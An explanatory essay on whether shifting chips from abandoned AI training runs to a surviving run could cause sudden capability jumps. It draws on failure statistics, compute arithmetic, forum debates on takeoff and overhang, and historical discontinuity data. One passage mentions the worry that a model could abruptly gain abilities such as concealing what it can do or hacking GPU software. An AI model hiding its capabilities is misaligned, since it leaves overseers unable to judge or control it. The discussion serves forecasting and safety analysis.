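# Could moving compute from failed training runs to surviving ones cause sudden jumps in AI capability?

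## Training runs, failed runs and sudden jumps

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors. A large developer has many training runs going at once, from small experiments to a few very big ones, and much of this work fails. When the developer stops a run, its chips become available for other work. A surviving run could therefore suddenly receive several times the computing power planned for it. It could conceivably then produce a model far better than people would expect from the pace of earlier models.

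A training run is one continuous attempt to train one model, beginning either from fresh starting weights or from a saved state. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. At each step the chips take a batch of data, compute the model's predictions for it, measure the error (the loss) and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. In pretraining, the first and most general stage, the data are text and code cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict the next one. Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, is

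$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token costs two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and four on the way back, when the chips work out the corrections.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion are active on any one token, and it was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. By the formula, that pretraining took roughly $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The team then mid-trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. After that they used reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model according to how its attempts at tasks score. For the RL stage, they trained five specialist versions and merged them into one. Each stage began from the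 saved result of the stage before, so a single named model can be the product of several runs. The team's release includes logs of 58 runs for six models.

Sources use "run" differently, which affects how to read their figures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts every restart as a new run, so a single ten-day job on 1,000 GPUs had 28 runs. Below, a job that crashes and resumes where it left off counts as one run.

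A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, from which the developer can resume the run or roll it back. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling training performance, explains that a complete checkpoint includes the parameters, the state of the optimizer (the running averages that govern how large each correction should be) and the seeds of the random number generators. The K2 team saved checkpoints about every 250 steps, or some 8 billion tokens for the largest model, and later deleted most of them.

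Stopping a run does not destroy it, because the developer can leave a checkpoint on disk for a month and then resume from it, possibly on a different number of chips. Wan and colleagues describe resuming jobs on newly assigned machines with the work divided differently among them. In the training recipe they outline, the number of machines grows during the stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Changing the number of chips part-way through a run is therefore ordinary engineering, but that doesn't show that the run will make good use of extra chips.

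Developers run many experiments because the big run is too expensive to use as a test. Pretraining took most of the compute in K2-Horizon, and the team made its key pretraining decisions beforehand, using small experiments. They fitted a rule for the learning rate (the size of each correction) across several model sizes and used it for the large ones. They chose the data mixture using benchmark scores predicted for full scale, because they did not want to rely directly on the scores from small trials. That caution seems well founded. Wan and colleagues report that engineering choices based on small tests often work poorly at large scale, and that some code errors don't appear until the real run. Developers therefore also need trials at intermediate sizes, and more trials during the main run, because engineers keep changing its code for months.

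A final training run is the run that produces a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work that comes before it: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas, and whole models that the company never releases. As the title indicates, the final run accounts for less than half of the spending.

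### Three things called failure

*Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, advises managers to expect failed training runs and not to overreact to them. People use the term "failed run" for at least three different events, and what happens to the chips is different in each.

The most frequent kind of failure is a crash. The chips in a large run work in lockstep, so one broken GPU can halt the entire job. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that saving checkpoints and redoing work lost in crashes took only about 2.1% of that run's time. ByteDance's engineers achieved 97% productive time over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

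Recovering a failed run also frees no compute for other runs. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes software that launches a run on the Aurora supercomputer with some spare machines in reserve, then swaps in a spare and restarts when a machine fails. The run keeps its full allotment and uses up part of the reserve as well. Failure statistics therefore need careful reading. Wan and colleagues tabulate tens of thousands of incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months, but the largest category, at 36%, is errors from the software layer that drives the GPUs, and another 17% are engineers stopping a job on purpose to change its code or data, so the table doesn't show how many training methods turned out badly.

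A run can also go wrong without ending. The loss may shoot up for a few steps, or a faulty machine may feed in invalid values that spread through the weights and into the checkpoints. The remedy is to roll back, which means returning to a checkpoint from before the trouble, changing something if necessary, and training that stretch again. The K2 team used a monitor that checked the loss every half hour and rolled the run back automatically if the loss rose far enough. Counting only rewinds of more than 250 steps, they rolled their largest model back 29 times in the first phase of pretraining and 11 times in the second. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 2% of the phase. Rollbacks like these waste compute in many small amounts, and the chips again stay with the run.

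Some bugs do more damage than a spike, because the loss curve can look healthy while the model learns the wrong thing. Patel's notes give three examples, two of which involve the "mixture of experts" design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. (The largest K2 model has 192 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.) If tokens choose their experts, some experts end up overloaded. Letting experts choose their tokens evens out the load, but then where a token is sent can depend on tokens that come later in the text. Those later tokens aren't available when the model is in use, so training has in effect leaked information about the answer. In the extreme case, according to *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, the flashcards that accompany the notes, the model learns to copy the answer and the training signal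 becomes useless. Patel passes on a rumour that this explains the disappointing performance of Meta's Llama 4. A related fault, in which overfull experts drop the tokens they rank lowest, apparently affected Google's Gemini 2 Pro.

The other example is about arithmetic. Chips that train a model together must constantly add up their separate corrections, and in the early training of GPT-4, on Patel's account, OpenAI's code did these sums in a 16-bit number format. The gaps between the numbers that such a format can represent widen as the numbers grow. Between 1 and 2 the gap is about 0.001, but from 2,048 upward it is 2, so adding 1 to 2,048 and rounding gives 2,048 again. A sum of ten thousand ones gets stuck there and comes out about five times too small. (Patel has the sum stick at 1,024, which is one doubling too early; the mechanism is as he describes it.)

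Patel heard all three stories from one person, whom he does not name, so they are better evidence of how pretraining can fail than of what happened to those particular models. The same person expected new faults to keep appearing at each new scale, which would mean that failed runs do not stop as developers gain experience.

A developer that finds such a bug goes back to a clean checkpoint or, if the bug was there from the first step, starts again. Starting again is expensive, but the new attempt normally needs the same chips as the old one, so the failure doesn't free any chips for the rest of the company.

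An abandoned run is one the developer gives up on because its method disappoints. The hardware and code work as intended, but the model is not good enough to justify finishing. Its last checkpoint may stay in storage indefinitely, but no chips are working on it. *No Second Run* (2026) documents a fairly clear case. Over about three months, a team stopped a pilot run at 1 trillion tokens, revised the data and the training recipe, stopped a second pilot at 3 trillion, revised again, and then trained the main model on about 11.8 trillion. At 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 for the first pilot, 52.0 for the second and 56.8 for the main run. At 3 trillion, the main run led the second pilot by 59.9 to 56.5. Continuing either pilot would have put more compute into a worse recipe.

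Of these failures, only abandonment reliably frees chips for other runs. The pilots are an imperfect example of the scenario because they were replaced by a successor with a better recipe. A more dramatic version needs several runs going side by side, most of which stop while one continues and gets their chips. Chips also become free without any failure whenever an experiment ends on schedule, so developers routinely move some compute between runs.

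### Jumps and takeoff

A sudden jump here means a gain in capability much larger than the recent trend would give in the same time. It is most naturally measured in months or years of ordinary progress. Suppose the best models have been gaining 12 points a year on some test, and a new model appears three months after the last one with a score 15 points higher. At the old pace those 15 points would have taken 15 months instead of three, so the new model is a year ahead of the trend. Measuring in time makes very different tests roughly comparable, even though 15 points on one may have nothing to do with 15 points on another. Identifying a jump still takes some judgement, because models arrive one at a time and so even steady progress comes in steps. A lead of a month or two over the trend is probably noise.

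This definition measures the trend against time rather than compute, so a model can be a sudden jump even if its capability is exactly what its training compute would predict. For example, a model trained with eight times the usual compute would still be a sudden jump if that increase came in a month, when it would have taken a year or more on trend.

The most relevant jump is in a single developer's best model, inside the company, on the day the model exists. If a company improves its models smoothly but releases them rarely, its progress will look sudden to the public. A company can also hide a real jump by holding the model back or releasing weaker versions first. A jump by one developer doesn't have to move the frontier, the level of the most capable models anywhere, because a company two years behind could catch up in one step without passing the leaders.

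Takeoff speed is a separate quantity that measures how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or from automating a modest share of work, to far beyond that. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes, lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the widely used concepts that Larsen considers bad because they are very unclear. Some forecasters use an economic definition and call a takeoff fast if economic output doubles in one year before it has ever completed a doubling in four years.

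Theories of takeoff are usually about feedback loops. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which impressive AI attracts investment that pays for larger training runs, and AI also speeds up AI research directly. A sudden jump could happen without either loop if, for example, one model came out a year ahead of the trend and progress then resumed at its old rate. A fast takeoff could also happen without a sudden jump, through many small improvements in quick succession.

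This section considers a developer that has several large training runs under way, abandons most of them, and gives their chips to one surviving run. All the runs use the developer's R&D compute, meaning the compute it uses to make models rather than to serve customers. The reallocation factor is the compute the surviving run receives per day after the move, divided by what it received per day before. If eight equal runs share a cluster and seven stop, the factor can be as high as eight. The run's total compute rises by less, because part of the run took place before the move. With a factor of eight, a run that gets the extra chips halfway through its planned schedule and still ends on time finishes with 4.5 times the planned compute. The question is whether the resulting model would be a sudden jump over the developer's previous best and, if so, how large the jump would be in months. Few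 authors have studied this exact question, so most of the evidence has to come from work done for other purposes.

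## The case that reallocation could cause a sudden jump

The argument for a sudden jump has five steps:

1. A developer divides its R&D compute among many training runs, so each run gets a modest share.
2. It abandons most of them because their methods disappoint.
3. Within days, it moves their chips to a run that is going well.
4. That run ends up with several times the compute the developer had planned for it.
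5. The finished model is much more capable than the trend in earlier models would predict.

Developers already do a version of the first three steps. For the argument to hold, the abandoned runs must also be big enough for their chips to make a difference to the surviving run, and they must stop early enough for that run to use those chips.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans ten equal runs of 100 days each and abandons nine of them on day 20. Assume for now that scaling is perfect, so a run with ten times as many chips does ten times as much useful training per day. The surviving run has 80 days of planned work left. With all ten shares of the chips, it does that work in eight days and finishes on day 28 instead of day 100.

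The developer could instead keep the original end date and train for longer. Taking the compute planned for one run as the unit, the survivor used 0.2 units in its first 20 days. It spends the remaining 0.8 of its schedule at ten times the rate, for a total of

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8.2$$

or 8.2 times its planned compute. The general formula is

$$M = s + (1 - s)\frac{N}{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs at the start, $k$ is the number that survive, $s$ is the fraction of the schedule that has passed when the others stop, and $M$ is each survivor's total compute as a multiple of its plan. $N/k$ is the reallocation factor. The formula assumes that the runs are equal in size, have the same end date and stop together, and that the survivors split the freed chips equally.

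The developer uses no more compute than it had budgeted. Ten full runs would have used ten units. The nine abandoned runs used 0.2 units each, or 1.8 in total, which leaves 8.2 for the survivor. The developer doesn't have to raise money, buy chips or build anything, which is a large part of the argument's appeal.

With ten runs at the start, the multiple varies like this:

| Others stop on | 1 survivor | 2 survivors | 5 survivors |
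|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Day 20 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Day 50 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Day 80 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The extra compute each surviving run gets depends heavily on how many runs survive. A developer that waits until day 50 to abandon nine of its ten runs still gives the last one 5.5 times its planned compute, while a developer that keeps five runs less than doubles their compute even if it abandons the others on day 10. If each of the ten runs independently has a one in ten chance of being worth continuing, the chance that exactly one survives is about 39%. The chance that none survives, leaving no run to move the chips to, is about 35%. Real runs share code, data and staff, so their successes and failures probably aren't independent.

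The nine runs don't have to stop on the same day. Suppose the developer abandons five on day 10, three more on day 20 and another on day 40. The surviving run trains at one, two, five and finally ten times its planned rate, and finishes with 7.3 times its planned compute. That total is not much lower than when all nine stop on the same day.

Perfect scaling is an optimistic assumption, especially for a run designed for a tenth as many chips. The developer could avoid part of this problem by discarding the survivor's weights on day 20, keeping the method, and starting a new, larger model on all the chips. By day 100 that model would have received 8.0 units, only 0.2 fewer than if the old run had continued. This would technically be a new run, but the developer would still end up with a model trained on about eight times the compute it had planned.

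### From extra compute to months of progress

Finishing early gives a fairly small jump. If the planned model would have been exactly on trend on day 100, having it on day 28 puts the developer 72 days ahead of trend. Keeping the original end date could give a larger jump. If the training compute of the developer's best models has been growing fourfold a year, an 8.2-fold increase would normally take about 18 months.

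That figure is too high as an estimate of the jump, because ordinary progress also comes from better algorithms. Forecasters often combine the two as effective compute, the amount of compute that would give the same result with older methods. If better algorithms contribute another factor of three each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and 8.2 times the compute is worth about ten months. Ten months would still be a sudden jump. (Both growth rates are assumptions, and the real trend could be faster or slower.)

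The size of a jump depends on how far the new model is ahead of the developer's previous best, but the 8.2 is a multiple of the compute planned for the surviving run. Suppose the previous best used half of an equally large cluster for 100 days, which is five units. The new model then has only 1.6 times as much compute as the previous best, despite having 8.2 times its planned amount. The argument is therefore strongest if the developer's earlier models also came from runs that had only a small share of its chips.

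Similarly, this kind of jump is most likely in a year when an unusually large share of a developer's runs fail. A company that abandons nine of every ten runs each year, and always gives their chips to the tenth, has a trend that already includes the benefit, so it would have to abandon more runs than usual to get a jump. If five of ten runs normally survive past day 20, each survivor normally gets 1.8 times its planned compute, so a sole survivor would get about 4.6 times the usual amount.

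### Why the survivor might be unusually good

The developer kept the surviving run because its method was working better than the others. In *No Second Run*, for example, the final recipe was ahead of both abandoned pilots at the same number of tokens. If the survivor's method is as good as doubling compute and the developer gives it 8.2 times its planned compute, the model has 16.4 times the effective compute of an average planned run. Reallocation accounts for only the factor of 8.2, because the better method would have helped anyway. The calculation also assumes the method keeps its advantage at larger scale, which many promising methods do not.

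Whether a developer abandons nine runs in ten depends partly on how much the methods differ. It has little reason to stop nine runs if all ten methods are about equally good, but if one is far better than the rest, it has a strong reason to stop the others and a valuable use for their chips. So the second and fifth steps of the argument support each other, because the survivor is likely to be exceptional in cases where a developer would abandon most of its runs.

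Some forum writers expect the method that leads to human-level AI to be like this. One of them thinks a more brain-like kind of AI would do little of interest until nearly all its parts were in place. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate its first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially everything. If he is right, the earlier attempts would look like failures, and a developer could reasonably abandon them one after another until one worked. This is far from certain, and critics reply that weaker versions of the method would be useful first.

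AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, gained a lot of skill from a modest increase in compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player, to about 4000, somewhat above the best human, while its total compute less than tripled. However, comparing two points in the same run can make the return on compute look better than it is. Developers usually make smaller corrections to the network late in training, which gives a gain near the end, and the same network size may not suit both amounts of compute. A larger version of the program seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. One forum estimate is that, with a well-chosen setup at each budget, going from a skilled player to one far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times the compute, well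 above the factor of 8.2 in the example.

Extra compute might also take a run past a point where some ability appears abruptly. Researchers have seen this in small networks, which can suddenly start getting new examples right long after fitting their training examples, a phenomenon called grokking. A developer that stopped training such a network on schedule might never see the change. In *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Ofer accepts that the probability a model assigns to each correct token can be a useful signal for predicting abrupt changes in its accuracy. But he asks what the equivalent signal would be for abilities such as concealing what it can do or hacking the low-level software in GPUs. His question is a reason to doubt that smooth curves rule out surprises, though it isn't evidence that eight times the compute would produce one.

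### The nearest published arguments

A search found no published source that explicitly states all five steps, so the full argument has to be assembled from statements by people discussing slightly different scenarios.

Ofer came closest, in a debate around 2019 with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah over "FOOM", a forum term for an extremely fast takeoff. Ofer's example was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out neural network designs and uses their scores to decide what to try next. In his scenario, a leading lab spends $1 billion on a single search over a slightly new range of designs. The search finds a complicated design, the lab trains a model of that design with a massive amount of compute, and the result is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking.

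Ofer would count the result as FOOM even if the candidates inside his search improve gradually, as long as the search yields AGI and no model from before the search came close to it. He finds this particularly plausible if nobody has run a search on a similar scale, or if this one takes a very different path through the possible designs, perhaps only because it began from different random numbers. He says the lab's search may, by luck, settle on a much better design than most searches find. Shah replied that a $100 million search would already have found something almost as good, and Ofer said he was agnostic about that.

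An architecture search resembles a set of parallel runs, because most candidates fail and the winner gets far more compute than the losers did. But Ofer's lab sets aside the $1 billion for the search from the start and doesn't take chips from other projects when they fail. He also relies mainly on the search finding an exceptional design. Reallocation could in principle cause a jump with a fairly ordinary method, if the extra compute were enough by itself.

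Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a decision that could suddenly increase one project's compute. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he debates an essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects slightly weaker AI systems to come before any very powerful one and to have large effects of their own. Yudkowsky answers that the slightly weaker system may exist without having much effect, because a different system produced the exciting result that persuaded a company's board to "go all in" and invest $100 million in scaling it up. In another sketch, developers get excited about an AI that is good at redesigning AI systems and give it ten times the GPU time. He offers this as one possibility among many and asks readers not to treat it as central to his view.

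Yudkowsky's point matters for reallocation because a decision to continue or stop can turn a small difference in two runs' scores into a very large difference in their compute. Suppose a developer continues only the runs that score above 50 on an internal test. A run that scores 49 on day 20 stops with 0.2 units of compute, while one that scores 51 goes on to receive 8.2 units, or 41 times as much, even though the two methods may have been almost equally good. Yudkowsky's scenarios differ from reallocation, however, because a success triggers both of them and no other run has to fail. In the boardroom version, the company also commits new money, which it would have to turn into chips before the run could use it.

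A third related argument is about "overhang", which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses to mean how much more capable leading labs could quickly make their systems, especially through larger training runs, if they chose to and nobody stopped them. It suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By that measure, a developer with ten equal runs has an overhang of one order of magnitude for any one of them, and slightly less once the runs have started.

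Overhang can also build up because nobody has a method that makes good use of the available compute. In one forum exchange, a writer proposed that fast takeoff could begin when somebody gets language models to learn reliably on their own, so that they keep improving from their own attempts as AlphaGo Zero did. Another writer said this would require developers to run short of data and go years without finding a way for models to learn on their own. Somebody would then have to find a method that works very well before anyone found one that works only moderately well. Developers would already have a large stock of compute, so they could quickly scale the method up by a factor of 100.

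The second writer didn't find this especially likely. He pointed out that the same scenario could follow from any sudden, large improvement in algorithms, and he saw no particular reason to expect one here. The scenario also requires a much larger increase than reallocation among ten runs could provide. It depends on a discovery that makes compute more valuable, whereas reallocation only makes compute available after other work has failed. Both could happen together if a developer found such a method in one of its runs and then stopped the others to free up compute for it.

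Vladimir Nesov, who often writes on forums about AI hardware, estimates from two very large American data centres, Colossus and Stargate Abilene, that the buildings, electrical substations and cooling take about nine months to build and the computing hardware takes another two or three to install. A developer that needs new facilities would therefore wait about a year. He also estimates that all the suitable hardware in the world amounts to less than 100 times what a single frontier training system uses, so a lab couldn't get a hundredfold increase within months even if it could take over everyone else's chips.

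Nesov thinks it more likely that someone will find a way to make a single AI smarter using the world's existing compute, even though the chips are scattered and the connections between them are slow. He thought reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers looked like a step in that direction, although when he wrote, nobody had shown that it would work at the necessary scale. He adds that once AGI exists, it may quickly find ways to use all this compute, which would make the chips more valuable for running AGI than for their previous uses.

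Nesov's reasoning supports the claim that reallocation could be fast, because chips that are already running can be switched to another job in days, while a new data centre takes about a year. His scenario could involve far more compute, since it draws on chips from many owners, not just those from one developer's failed runs. But it also requires somebody to work out how to improve one model across scattered sites. A developer that moves chips between runs inside one data centre avoids that problem, but can't give the surviving run more compute than the data centre has.

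## The case that the gain would be small or gradual

Critics of sudden jumps have mostly addressed a larger question than one developer's failed runs, usually whether AI could go from unimpressive to human-level in a single step. Moving compute from failed runs to surviving ones involves less extra compute than that scenario, and a model ten months ahead of trend would already count as a jump. Some of the critics' objections therefore apply less well here than they first seem to.

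### A smaller search should find something almost as good

Rohin Shah argued, in reply to Ofer's $1 billion architecture search, that a search with a tenth of the budget should already have found a design almost as good, though not necessarily AGI itself. He reasoned that whatever a design needs in order to be AGI, a design with a little less of it is easier to find, so developers should find the weaker version first.

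Ten times the budget can buy up to ten times as many candidate designs, or candidates up to ten times as large. Shah gave two simple models of what more candidates would do. In one of them, the search picks designs at random. If each draw has a probability $p$ of being AGI, the chance that $n$ draws include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

and ten times as many draws can raise this chance by a factor of ten at most. If the $1 billion search had an even chance of finding AGI, the $100 million search would have had about a 7% chance.

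That isn't much of an objection by itself, since the smaller search would still usually fail. Shah also needs designs that are almost AGI to be far more common than designs that are AGI, and he expected a difference of several orders of magnitude. He imagined a design with 1,000 settings, ten options for each, and one best combination. There are 9,000 designs that differ from the best in a single setting and about 40 million that differ in two. If one wrong setting leaves a design almost as good, the smaller search would be practically certain to find an almost-AGI design in any case where the larger search had an even chance of finding AGI. (Blind luck would never find one design in $10^{1000}$, but the argument only needs the ratio.)

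The other model gives each design a random score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. On average, $n$ draws divide that range into $n + 1$ equal gaps, and the best draw sits one gap below the top, so its expected score is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

If the quality of designs is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected quality of the best one is 0.909 after ten draws, 0.990 after a hundred and 0.999 after a thousand. Once a search has tried a hundred designs, trying another nine hundred adds only about 0.009.

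This result depends heavily on the ceiling at 1. If scores instead had no ceiling and the chance of a design scoring above $x$ were $1/x$, ten times as many draws would typically give a best score ten times as high. Shah conceded that real designs are probably more concentrated at the bad end than in his model, but said that developers handle this with gradient descent or evolutionary search, which improve a design step by step.

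Ofer answered that real architecture searches work that way too, so models of random picking don't describe them. He accepted that good designs might not be fragile, meaning that a small change wouldn't break them, but said they could still be very hard to find, perhaps one in $10^{10}$ of the designs that a search could end up with. A step-by-step search might also pass through almost-AGI designs on its way to AGI. A smaller search would end with an almost-AGI design only if it got stuck there, and perhaps few searches do. Shah replied that the $100 million search would still have reached those designs.

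Shah and Ofer did not resolve their disagreement, which depends on whether a search that runs out of money stops just short of the best designs or far short of them. Shah's view seems the better default, because Ofer describes how a search could succeed abruptly but gives little reason to expect that it would. Neither had data from real searches at this scale.

Reallocation, however, doesn't increase the number of methods a developer tries. It only makes one of the ten training runs bigger. Shah's two models therefore have little bearing on it, and his remarks about size are more relevant. He allowed that larger AI models might turn out to be hugely more intelligent, but said that experience up to then didn't suggest it. He saw no reason why a larger model should be AGI when a smaller one was nowhere near it.

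Shah was also arguing against a much bigger change than a year's lead. He meant a fast takeoff as defined by how quickly economic output doubles. A model ten months ahead of trend could easily fall short of that, so Shah could be right about AGI even if a developer got a sudden jump by moving compute out of its failed runs.

### Trying an intermediate size first

In a later forum discussion, another writer expected more methods like BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's design was not much better than earlier recurrent networks on small datasets, but it gained more from scale. The writer thought a company such as OpenAI would try the next such method with 100 or 10,000 times the compute to see what happened.

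Shah replied that nobody would go straight to 10,000 times the compute. A run with 100 times the compute costs only 1% as much, so the developer would do that first to check that the method worked. He also thought that the cost made a discontinuity from compute nearly impossible, and he wished people would state their predictions in dollars and compare them with current spending. When someone raised the idea of going from GPT-3 to a model the size of a human brain, a 500,000-fold increase in compute costs, he estimated that the final run alone would cost between the high hundreds of billions and the low trillions of dollars.

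The objection about money doesn't apply to reallocation, because the developer already has the chips. The 1% figure doesn't apply either. A test at the midpoint in orders of magnitude would use 1% of the full run's compute for a 10,000-fold run, but 10% for a 100-fold run and 32% for a tenfold run. When ten runs share a cluster, an intermediate test therefore takes a substantial share of the compute, and the freed chips may sit idle while engineers decide what to do.

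A short test would still leave most of the extra compute for training. In the example where nine of ten runs stop on day 20, suppose the developer spends ten days testing the surviving method on all the freed chips before adding them to the surviving run. That run then finishes with 7.3 times its planned compute instead of 8.2. A cautious developer would probably accept that reduction.

The surviving run itself also passes through the intermediate levels of compute. If it gets all the chips from day 20 and scaling is perfect, it reaches its originally planned compute on day 28, twice that on day 38 and four times that on day 58. The gain is gradual in the sense that the company's engineers can test checkpoints along the way. But the run still goes from one to 8.2 times its planned compute in 72 days, an increase that would take about 18 months on the ordinary trend.

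The objection is stronger if developers need experience at each scale before they can use the next one well. The research group AI Impacts suggests that a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of $10^{27}$ a year earlier, though it doesn't know how much better. Ten days of testing can't replace that year of experience, so a developer that skips the intermediate scale may waste part of the extra compute, and one that takes the time to learn will improve more gradually.

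Some developers would already have experience with large runs, because their previous best model used a large share of the cluster. But they would gain the least, because a run on all the chips would not be much bigger than that model's. A developer whose earlier models were all small could get a bigger jump, but it would be working at a scale it had never tried.

Shah called jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 rare but possible, though he didn't consider that one an important discontinuity, even ignoring the models in between. Another participant put the increase in that step at almost a hundredfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase would take more than three years, so a step that Shah considers modest could be a large jump when measured in time. He cared about whether such steps would defeat an engineering approach to safety, in which developers notice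 problems and fix them as they arise, and he thought they wouldn't.

### Moving chips may already be part of the trend

If a developer always moves chips from weak training runs to strong ones, doing so again would not cause a jump in capability, because the developer's past rate of progress already includes the benefit.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* responds to the idea that, just as bigger brains made humans much more capable than other apes, more hardware might improve AI disproportionately. It similarly argues that if extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. They would get a jump only if the opportunity to use more appeared suddenly.

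An opportunity of this kind appears when runs fail. The developer kept its chips in ten separate runs because it didn't know which method would work, and concentrating them becomes attractive only once it finds out. But if this happens in every round of training, the opportunity isn't new. The same AI Impacts page makes a similar point about copying software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines at almost no cost, but those machines already have a slightly worse audio player, so copying can amplify a jump without causing one. Likewise, freed chips would usually go to a method slightly better than the previous round's best method, which also got freed chips.

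A round with unusually few survivors could still beat the trend. For a developer that starts ten runs and stops the failures on day 20, the table shows how often only one run would survive and how far ahead of the trend it would be. The figures are based on the assumptions that runs succeed or fail independently, that the trend reflects the usual number of survivors, and that effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

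| Chance that each run succeeds | Usual number of survivors | Usual multiple of planned compute | Lead over trend with one survivor | Chance of exactly one survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 8.2 | none | 39% |
| 20% | 2 | 4.2 | 3 months | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.9 | 5 months | 12% |
| 50% | 5 | 1.8 | 7 months | 1% |

A developer that would gain a seven-month lead from having only one surviving training run almost never ends up with just one, and developers that often do gain little or no lead from it. This is probably the most serious objection to the claim that reallocating compute would regularly cause large jumps.

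The best answer is that runs don't fail independently. Suppose each run normally has a 50% chance of success, but in one round out of ten a flaw in shared code or data cuts this to 10%. The developer would then have exactly one surviving run in about 5% of rounds instead of 1%. That is still uncommon, but across several large developers it could happen every few years.

A developer could also get a one-time jump when it first adopts the practice. If it used to let weak runs finish and now stops them early, its next model gets a boost that earlier ones didn't have. Shah made the same point about automating part of AI research, arguing that unless a jump comes as soon as machines replace people, the automated process becomes the new baseline and later systems look like ordinary improvements on it.

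### How often technologies jump

One of Shah's complaints about Ofer's scenario was that nobody had shown it to be likely, even though it couldn't be ruled out. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how likely jumps are in general.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, explosives and chess programs. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the 200-unit gain would represent 100 years of progress, a discontinuity of 95 years. They recorded discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called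 a discontinuity "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departed from an established trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities, and classes 39 of them as large but only 20 of the 88 as robust. Ten events produced all the discontinuities that were both large and robust. These events included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. The paper estimates that a trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once every thousand years on average, but that these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

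About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It gives a rough guess that four would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, and suggests that even four may be too many.

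AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate "extremely low" and said it had seen no convincing argument for expecting a large discontinuity around AGI, though it considered the question open. It had then verified only about five discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress. After the larger study, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

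The study counted only leads of more than ten years, so these figures don't measure how often a technology gets ten months or even five years ahead of its trend. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a lead that long. But Grace notes that one chess result in 2008 was four years ahead, and that AlexNet, a neural network that did very well in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. Both would probably count as sudden jumps by the definition used here.

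The results also depend on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. With their usual choice of a straight line or an exponential curve, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876. With a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster and faster towards a particular date, it had none. Land speed records had no discontinuities when compared with one straight line through the whole history, but four when compared with a series of shorter lines. All ten trends that changed between looking linear and looking exponential had discontinuities, while trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Similarly, if an AI developer's progress had recently sped up, the same model could be a year ahead of the long-run trend and exactly on the recent one.

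Whether a gain looks gradual also depends on how it is measured. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that gradual takeoff was much more likely than discontinuous takeoff, but he expected the number of tasks on which AI beats people to rise rather suddenly. He thought most tasks depend on a few underlying abilities, so even steady improvement in those abilities could make many tasks possible at about the same time.

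The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Training compute is more like a ship's size than like its usefulness, so a sudden increase in compute seems easier to get than an equally sudden increase in capability.

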